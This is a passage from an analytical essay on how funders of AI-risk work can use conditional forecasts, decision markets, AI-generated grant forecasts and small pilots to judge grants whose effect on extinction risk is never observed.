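The conditional trees can be misread in the same way. The superforecasters thought extinction somewhat less likely if nobody has built an aligned, broadly capable AI by 2070. They may have reasoned that in such a world nobody had built any broadly capable AI. A funder who read the lower probability as an effect of not building aligned AI would conclude that alignment research is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues had not told forecasters to restrict their trees to causes and effects.

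Will Aldred raised a related objection in reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The experts' answers implied that extinction is more than twice as likely if developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI as it is if they don't. Aldred accepted that such an event would be a sign of danger, but pointed out that it might also reduce the risk by frightening governments and companies into acting. A single conditional forecast combines the two, but a funder deciding whether to help publicise AI accidents needs a separate estimate of how much the reaction would reduce the risk.

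For grants, the bias is often in the opposite direction, making a grant look more effective than it is. A group that raises its full budget probably has good staff and an attractive plan, so forecasters will expect more of it if they hear that it is fully funded. Some of the success they expect would have come without the last donor's money.

### Asking about the choice itself

The simplest remedy is to word the question so that forecasters can't infer anything else about the world from the choice. The funder can ask, "Suppose a coin toss decides whether the treaty takes effect tomorrow. What is the risk of extinction if it does, and what is it if it doesn't?" Forecasters should assume the same world up to the toss in both cases but let anything after it differ, including companies' behaviour, which the treaty is meant to change. In the hypothetical case, this wording should bring the answers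 to 3.75% and 5%.

Forecasters can also answer separately for each level of danger. The treaty would then appear to lower the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 9% when danger is high and from 2% to 1.5% when it is low. This works only if they have identified whatever leads governments to sign, and there may be several causes.

A forecast of what would happen if a decision were made at random can be scored only if the decision is sometimes made that way. In a lottery, cases with good and bad prospects are equally likely to be chosen, so the outcomes show the effect of the choice. Governments won't use a lottery to decide whether to sign a treaty, but a funder could use one to choose among applicants it finds hard to rank.

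### Markets that make decisions

Some people want to use market prices to choose between interventions. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. A decision market consists of one such market for each option, and the prices determine which option is chosen. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government called futarchy, in which voters would set the goals and market prices would determine the policies.

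If organisers cancel the bets on options nobody chose, a decision market about the treaty could settle at 7.6% and 3.8%, which would favour rejecting it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to futarchy early on, using an imagined presidential election in which the markets lead a country to the wrong decision. The blogger Dynomight also makes it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, and says that ways to get causal answers from markets exist but are "painful". In his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson points out that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem.

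The two agree more than their titles suggest, since both accept that the problem can be fixed. A funder with hundreds of small grants could decide a few of them at random and lose little. But for a treaty, or for the largest grant of the year, Dynomight is surely right that the fix is painful.

*Replication Markets* (2020) describes how to keep the cost down. Its organisers wanted forecasts of whether many published studies would replicate, but could afford to repeat only a few. A simple rule would be to give each study a 5% chance of selection and multiply the payouts on the selected ones by 20. Traders then have a reason to forecast every study carefully, even though 95% of the bets never pay. A funder could do the same by deciding 5% of its grants by lottery and paying out bets only on those grants.

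Randomness in the choice also helps to keep traders honest. Suppose option A has an 80% chance of success and option B has a 70% chance, but the market forecasts are 80% for A and 40% for B. A trader who knows the true chances can't earn anything if the organisers choose A. If he pushes the forecast for B up to 81%, they will choose B, and under the usual scoring rules he can expect to profit from getting the worse option chosen, because 81% is much closer to the truth than 40% was. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result of this kind by Othman and Sandholm, and says that using such markets for real decisions seems to be a hard problem in general. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a rule that always picks the option with the best forecast can fail to reward honesty whatever the scoring, but a rule with some randomness can reward it.

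Since nobody could collect a bet on extinction, funders could use decision markets only for nearer outcomes, such as whether a bill passes.

### Eighteen proposals at three funding levels

In 2026, the company FutureSearch applied conditional forecasts to grants. For *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, it collected 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July. Its AI forecaster estimated each proposal's chance of success if a donor gave none, some or all of the money it still needed to reach its fundraising goal. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

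The question was whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a demanding and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch chose to forecast such actions because they can be verified, as when a member of parliament signs a statement, whereas people can disagree about whether a project had any impact. It left out proposals that the question didn't suit, such as those meant to raise awareness. Some of the outcomes were easier to achieve than this description suggests. The AI Digest project, for example, needed only three citations, and those from national news outlets counted.

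These are five of the results, with the cost of each percentage point added:

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Request | Chance with $0 | Chance with the full amount | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 members of the European Parliament or of G7 legislatures outside the US sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its new methods for proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | $154,000 |
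| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its participants' projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

A donor can't rank the proposals by the last column, because 250 signatures and two adopted student projects aren't equally valuable. Comparing funding levels within a single proposal is more useful. The first $250,000 for ControlAI would add 15 points, at about $17,000 per point, and the remaining $750,000 would add 16, at about $47,000 per point. A donor who trusted these figures might prefer to give several groups part of what they asked for.

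FutureSearch told its forecaster to treat the donation as a decision and to allow for other donors filling the gap. It had noticed that AI agents otherwise tend to forecast for a world where the proposal happens to be fully funded, which would bring back the bias in favour of popular groups.

It also gave three of the proposals to another AI agent, Claude Code, with the same instructions. For Transluce, the two agents' estimates were close, at 25% and 21% with no donation. For ControlAI, Claude estimated 55% and FutureSearch 39%. Claude used the group's own count of its supporters, and treated an evaluation of the campaign as independent although some of its authors were on the group's staff. For GPAI Policy Lab, Claude estimated 28% and FutureSearch 11%, but here Claude had found favourable evidence that FutureSearch missed: the lab's head sits on a scientific panel that advises on the EU's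 AI law, and enforcement of the relevant rules began in August 2026. The 17-point difference between the agents on this proposal is larger than the 16 points that $2.47 million was supposed to add.

FutureSearch sells this forecaster, so its favourable comparison with a rival needs independent confirmation. The company contacted none of the applicants, and checked the most important claims only for the three featured proposals. It says its forecaster has beaten leading AI agents on thousands of other questions. That record may be a good reason to trust its forecast for the funding level a donor chooses, but not its estimate of how much the money changes the outcome.

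Only one funding level will happen, so only the forecast for that level can be scored. If donors give ControlAI the full $1 million, someone can score FutureSearch's 70% forecast in 2029, but nobody can score its 39% forecast for no funding. A rival who forecast 68% without the money and 70% with it would get the same score, even though he thinks the $1 million adds 2 percentage points and FutureSearch thinks it adds 31.

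Donors could test the differences together by choosing nine of the 18 proposals at random and funding those in full. Based on FutureSearch's numbers, about 4.3 of the nine funded projects should succeed, compared with about 3.0 of the other nine. Chance alone would often produce a gap that size. Donors would need roughly 180 proposals in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting an effect this large.

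### Conditional forecasts for the audit grant

A funder considering the hypothetical $2 million audit campaign can start with an outcome that will be known soon, such as whether the bill becomes law within three years. The funder asks each forecaster to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the campaign gets the money, and to estimate the bill's chance of becoming law in each case. A forecaster might answer 30% with the money and 20% without it.

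A funder should also ask forecasters for a range for how much the grant would change the bill's chances. If asked about the two cases separately, a forecaster might put the bill's chances at 15% to 50% with the grant and 10% to 40% without it. These ranges overlap mostly because the forecaster is uncertain about the legislature, which is the same in both cases, so the overlap doesn't mean the grant might do harm. Asked directly how much the grant would add, the same forecaster might say between 2 and 18 percentage points.

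Next the funder looks for events whose outcomes will be known before its next decision and could change its view of the grant. It could use the interview method, though McCaslin and colleagues found the full process laborious and would now write only one or two questions per interview. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists four of the original questions for anyone to forecast. A trial audit with planted flaws would suit this grant better than any of those four. The figures below are hypothetical.

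| Result of the trial by next June | Chance | Fall in existential risk from the grant | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors find at least half the planted flaws | 40% | 0.019 percentage points | $105 million |
| They find fewer | 60% | 0.004 percentage points | $500 million |
| Average | | 0.010 percentage points | $200 million |

The funder can check these numbers with the averaging rule, since 0.4 × 0.019 + 0.6 × 0.004 = 0.010. If a forecaster's answers for the two results average 0.015, either they or her original 0.010 must change, and she should decide which before the trial starts. (The rule doesn't apply in the same way to the coin-toss forecasts unless the funder really does toss a coin. In the treaty example, 3.75% and 5%, weighted by how often governments sign, come to about 4.8%, while the true overall risk is 4.5%.)

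The funder should ask separately what an alarming event, such as a serious AI accident, would reveal about the danger and what it would lead governments and companies to do. Otherwise the funder may count public fear as part of the danger, or overlook the danger because it expects a strong response.

When the trial ends, each forecaster gives a new estimate, and the funder compares it with the estimate she had said she would give after that result. If she had predicted a drop to 0.004 after a bad result but stays at 0.010, her conditional forecasts are a poor guide to her later views. The funder can learn this within a year. It can also score the forecast for the choice it made about the grant and keep the other forecast on file, marked as unscored, so that nobody later mistakes accurate forecasts of outcomes for evidence that the forecasters can predict a grant's effects.

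## Deciding how much to experiment without outcome feedback

A pilot, such as a trial audit, is a small early version of a programme that a funder pays for partly to find out whether to pay for more. It costs money that the funder could have spent on another grant. How much to spend on pilots should depend on how much the funder can learn from them, which may be very little if nobody will ever see whether the risk fell.

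### The case for backing untested work

*Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (Askell, 2019) compares two interventions with the same expected benefit, one well tested and the other hardly tested. Askell argues for choosing the hardly tested one, because trying it produces evidence that can improve later decisions. Many donors would choose the well-tested one.

Askell's argument depends on how easily new evidence would change a belief. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should give heads a 50% chance, and so should someone who has tossed it a million times and seen heads about half the time. Five heads in a row should change the first person's estimate a good deal and the second person's hardly at all. Askell says the first person's estimate has low resilience.

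Her talk *The Moral Value of Information* (Askell, 2017) gives a medical example. Doctors can't tell two diseases apart. They have two well-tested drugs, each costing $100, and each adds ten years of life for patients with one disease and nothing for patients with the other, or five years on average. A new drug at the same price is equally likely to add two years or ten for every patient, so its average is six. A $5,000 trial would settle which. If the answer were two, doctors would go back to the old drugs, so with the trial patients can expect

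0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 years

instead of six. The same $5,000 would buy the new drug for 50 patients and add 300 years of life, so the trial is worthwhile if it helps more than 200 later patients. (The talk says 2,000, but its own figures give 200.)

Askell thinks exploring is most valuable when donors are very unsure how good an intervention is, can use the answer many times, and can get it cheaply and without a harmful delay. Her argument is about interventions with equal expected benefits, which may be rare. She also notes that an initially sceptical donor may need strong evidence before expecting any intervention to do much better than nothing.

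The doctors in her example will find out how long their patients live. If every patient moved away and was never heard from again, the doctors would learn nothing from the trial, however fragile their beliefs were. Funders trying to prevent extinction are very unsure which interventions work, but they can't find out, however much they spend.

### A pilot with 10 units of money

Suppose a hypothetical funder has 10 units of money. Programme A reliably gives 1 unit of benefit for each unit spent. Programme B gives 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.75. A funder who could learn nothing would spend all 10 on A and get 10 units of benefit. It could instead spend 1 unit on B and then decide where the other 9 should go. With perfect feedback, the average total is

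0.75 + 9 × (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) = 14.25

With a proxy that gives the right answer 80% of the time, B works and gets a good result in 20% of cases, and gets a bad result in 65%. The total is then

0.75 + 9 × (0.20 × 3 + 0.65 × 1) = 12

| Feedback from the pilot | Chance that B works after a good result | Average total | Gain from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 14.25 | 4.25 |
| Proxy right 80% of the time | 57% | 12.0 | 2.0 |
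| Proxy right 60% of the time | 33% | 9.75 | −0.25 |
| None | 25% | 9.75 | −0.25 |

The pilot is worth paying for only if its result can change the funder's decision. B is the better choice only if its chance of working is above one third, and a good result from the 60% proxy raises that chance to exactly one third. The funder therefore has no reason to switch and has wasted part of the unit it spent on B. This would be true even if it had 990 units left to spend instead of 9.

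*A general treatment of the moral value of information* estimates a trial's value by multiplying the number of times people will use the result by the chance that it changes their minds and the benefit of changing, then subtracting the cost of the trial. For the perfect pilot, this gives 9 × 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 = 4.25.

A funder that trusts its proxy too much can do worse than one with no feedback. If the funder believes the proxy is right 80% of the time, but it is no better than a coin toss, following it loses about 1.4 units. This is a serious danger when nobody can check a proxy against extinction.

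In the hypothetical trial audit, a good result would lower the campaign's estimated cost to $105 million per percentage point of risk, and a bad one would raise it to $500 million. If the funder's best alternative costs $80 million per point, neither result would change its choice. If the alternative costs $150 million, a good result would lead the funder to choose the campaign, and its $2 million would remove 0.019 points of risk instead of 0.0133. Since a good result has a 40% chance, the trial is worth about 0.0023 points, which would cost about $340,000 to buy through the alternative. The funder shouldn't pay more than that for the trial unless the result would also help with other grants.

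### Can funders learn enough?

Some donors prefer causes with measurable results because they don't believe anyone can learn which grants reduce extinction risk. In a talk, Greaves (2020) describes how donors spent millions of dollars on PlayPumps, roundabouts that pumped village water when children played on them. The PlayPumps turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. A reader of the talk replied that they often couldn't distinguish projects meant to help the far future from PlayPumps. People found the problem with the pumps by measuring the results, but a grant meant to reduce extinction risk could do harm for decades without anyone noticing.

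GiveWell's estimate for vitamin A was wrong by a factor of almost five, but GiveWell was able to correct it. If two fields start with equally bad ideas and only one can find its failures, that field will end up with much better ideas. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* goes further and argues that focusing on the long term destroys the means of making progress.

This view is more persuasive about experiments than about grants. If nothing can be learned, there is no reason to pilot B, but its expected benefit is unchanged. If B had a 40% chance of working, it would average 1.2 units and beat A without any feedback. The sceptics therefore also need to argue that people overestimate programmes they can't check. That is quite likely, because a funder who picks the most promising of many uncertain ideas will tend to pick one it has overrated. In this example, a true chance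 of 33% instead of 40% would be enough to eliminate B's advantage.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, argues in replies to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023) that the earlier steps in a project give enough feedback. His team looks for viruses in genetic sequencing data. It can find out how much of a virus the data will contain when a given share of people are infected, compare ways of preparing samples, and test whether its methods would recognise a known virus without using information specific to that virus. In this last test, the researchers already know the answer, as they do when they plant a flaw for auditors to find.

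A commenter, CEvans, replied that these results are several layers of proxies away from a reduction in risk. To connect the results to risk, a funder would have to guess how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, how often better detection would catch something that others would have missed, and how much early warning would help. CEvans also thought biosecurity had an unusually clear path from research to results compared with AI alignment.

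Both seem right, but about different decisions. Kaufman's feedback is enough to choose a sampling method, and probably to identify the better of two detection teams, but not to decide whether a funder should move money from pandemic detection to AI safety.

CEvans concluded that funders can't do better than judge people's track records and the quality of their reasoning. The best argument for this is that funders can examine both now, and that people who have done difficult work well are more likely to do it well again.

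Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wanted something more open to inspection. He pointed out that in global health, people can argue very well for an intervention that does little good. He made two quick estimates in micro-dooms, or one-in-a-million cuts in risk. A campaign with a 4% chance of passing a law that would cut the risk by one percentage point is worth 400. For a year's research by an average MATS graduate, he assumed that 3,000 years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needs:

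0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000 ≈ 1.7 micro-dooms

Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing. He also warned that the AI companies might capture the new regulator, in which case the law would raise the risk by five percentage points. A one in six chance of that would cancel the whole expected benefit. The estimates are still useful because they give critics a specific number to dispute. CEvans, for example, asked what "half of what humanity needs" could mean.

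People who judge track records also need feedback on their own judgement. Another commenter had reviewed AI safety organisations for years. The reviews became a large and painful job, and the commenter never learned how many people the reviews helped.

### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves examines the worry that an action's unforeseeable effects matter more than its foreseeable ones. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and that changes which children are later born and everything those children do. These effects won't cancel out exactly. The combined size of many independent random effects tends to grow with the square root of their number.

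Greaves thinks such effects can still cancel out in expectation, because nobody has more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to a terrible future than that ignoring her will. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cases, people have reasons on both sides but can't tell how to weigh them. For example, bed nets might increase or reduce the future population, and either change might be good or bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

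In her talk, Greaves considers several responses to cluelessness, including giving up on trying to do the most good and guessing at all of an action's effects, however far in the future. She tentatively prefers to work directly on the far future, for example by preventing extinction, because it should be clearer whether that work does good or harm than it is for bed nets. This is less reassuring for AI governance, where it is often unclear whether an intervention helps or harms. But cluelessness doesn't favour measurable causes either, since the unmeasured effects of bed nets are part of the problem.

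In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that evidence this poor may not justify any single probability. A reasonable person might instead hold a range of probabilities and follow the maximality rule, preferring one option to another only if it does better at every probability in the range. Under this rule, a donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to a charity that grants wishes to sick children. Mogensen says there is no good evidence that efforts to prevent extinction achieve their ultimate aims, and none "in the offing." He is inclined to believe the usual priorities are right, but can't find a theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

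Some pilots are still worthwhile under the rule. If the funder can only put B's chance of working between 10% and 50%, the maximality rule allows it to spend everything on A or everything on B. The table assumes that the funder always follows the pilot's signal.

| Plan | Total if B's chance is 10% | Total if B's chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 10 | 10 |
| Everything on B | 3 | 15 |
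| Pilot with perfect feedback | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Pilot with an 80% proxy | 9.1 | 16.8 |

The pilot with perfect feedback beats both plans without a pilot at every probability in the range, so the rule requires it. With the 80% proxy, the pilot is worse than A if B's chance is 10%, so the rule allows the pilot but doesn't require it. Poor feedback therefore weakens the case for a pilot more when the funder's beliefs are this vague.

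Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as low resilience, meaning that the funder can still assign a probability of 25% but expects that good evidence would easily change it. This restores Askell's case for experimenting, but the research is valuable only if someone can find that evidence.

*Beyond intervention and inaction* argues that exploring can be rational even with "no referee", because the possible losses are limited and researchers might discover new sources of feedback, such as signs inside an AI system that predict dangerous behaviour. By a rough calculation, if feedback starts out 60% accurate, the pilot is worth running only if it has at least an 11% chance of revealing a signal that is 80% accurate in time for the funder to use it. A chance that high seems plausible for some research on how AI models work. The claim that losses are limited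 is harder to accept, because research can also speed up dangerous technology.

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a series of essays that impartial concern for all consequences can't guide action, partly because people are unaware of many of the possibilities. In June 2026, *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) announced $7,000 in prizes for replies to the essays, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the debate, points out that other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide people if he is right.

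### What a pilot can teach when nobody sees the outcome

A programme can fail because its staff can't carry it out, or because the work has no effect on the risk even when they do it well. A pilot can detect the first kind of failure without any information about extinction. Suppose B has a 50% chance of competent execution and, if staff execute it well, a 50% chance of producing 3 units of benefit. A pilot that only reveals whether they can do the work gives

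0.75 + 9 × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 12

This is a gain of 2.0, the same as from the 80% proxy. But if the team already had a 90% chance of doing the work well, and the main doubt was whether the idea was good, success in the pilot would raise B's average only from 0.75 to 0.83, and the funder would still choose A. Pilots are therefore more useful for testing new teams with fairly well-understood plans than for testing excellent teams with poorly understood ones.

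The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund counts the information a grant could provide as a reason to fund it. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, the fund's team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's AI safety videos, partly to learn whether this approach could work. Other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside papers and long blog posts. The grant settled whether Miles could attract a large audience, and the team now considers it one of its better grants.

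A pilot can also reveal options that nobody had considered. For example, a funder that treated the veto of SB 1047 simply as a failed test of state legislation might have stopped funding work in California just before the governor's experts helped shape SB 53.

### Running out of time

Information is useful only if it arrives before the funder has to spend the money. Suppose AI progress reduces the good that safety spending can do by 10% for each year of delay. Spending everything on A immediately gives an average total of 10 units. With the 80% proxy, a one-year pilot still does better, at 10.9 units, but a two-year pilot does slightly worse, at 9.9.

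The results can also go out of date. A commenter in Eevee's discussion thought charity evaluators work best when organisations have track records, their programmes stay the same for several years and the field doesn't change too fast. AI safety does poorly on most of these conditions.

Funders can run several short pilots at once instead of one after another. While they wait for results, they can continue their best current grants and hold back only the money that a result could redirect. They can learn faster from tests on AI models than from policy campaigns, because researchers can run thousands of model tests in a week.

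### Pilots that could do harm

The calculations so far assume that B does nothing if it fails. If it instead does 1 unit of harm for every unit spent, the gain from a pilot with perfect feedback falls from 4.25 to 3.5. With the 80% proxy, a gain of 2.0 becomes a loss of 0.1, because the pilot itself may do harm and the funder will sometimes expand a harmful programme by mistake.

Making a pilot smaller reduces only the harms that grow with spending. A researcher needs very little money to publish a method that makes AI systems more capable, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. If a pilot had a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 50 units regardless of its size, its expected harm would be 5 units, more than the 4.25 units that perfect feedback is worth.

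ARM Fund says it screens out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm, and is especially concerned about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. A funder can sometimes test a risky idea in a sealed simulation or ask a few critics to review it privately. If neither is possible, the funder should be more reluctant to pilot that idea than one that would, at worst, waste money.

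### Sizing, diversifying and stopping

Before paying for a pilot, a funder should write down which results would lead it to move money, how much it would move and where. It can then work out how accurate the pilot's signal must be. The benefits below are per unit spent, and A still gives 1.

| Chance that B works | Benefit if it works | Accuracy the signal must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 60% |
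| 10% | 3 | 82% |
| 10% | 8 | 56% |

When an intervention is unlikely to succeed but would have a very large payoff if it did, a pilot can be worth running even if it provides only weak evidence. This supports hits-based giving, but the funder has to believe the payoff would be that large, and a pilot usually can't test that.

A pilot should be only as large as it needs to be to produce a useful signal. In the original example, spending 2 units on the pilot instead of 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the proxy's accuracy from 80% to more than 85%. A larger pilot also leaves less money to redirect. For work on AI systems, it may be more useful to spend the extra money on a better test than on doubling the size of the project.

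Several different pilots are usually better than one. If the funder can find programmes like B that succeed or fail independently, and has an 80% proxy for each, it gains 2.0 from one pilot, 2.8 from two and 2.9 from three. The gain falls to 2.5 with four, because too little money remains to fund the winner. These figures assume that the proxies don't share a flaw.

Diversifying works less well when grants work against each other. Greaves gives the example of two donors, one working to increase the future population and the other to reduce it. Their efforts cancel out, and they would do better to agree on something else to fund. A funder that pays one group to speed up AI development and another to slow it down could waste money in the same way. It should spread its money over different ways of reaching a goal it has reason to want, and pay for research on goals when it doesn't know whether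 achieving them would be good or bad.

The funder should also decide in advance when to stop. After a bad result from the 80% proxy, B's chance of working falls to about 8%. A good result in a second pilot would only bring it back to 25%, which is still too low to justify switching from A. The funder should therefore stop after the first bad result, unless it can afford a much better test.

After a good result, the funder should pay in instalments instead of handing over all 9 units at once. If it spends 1 more unit on B and gets another independent reading from the proxy before committing the other 8, it gains a further 0.9 units on average. The funder should tell the grantee about this arrangement before the grantee hires staff, and should set aside enough money to close the project properly if the second reading is bad.
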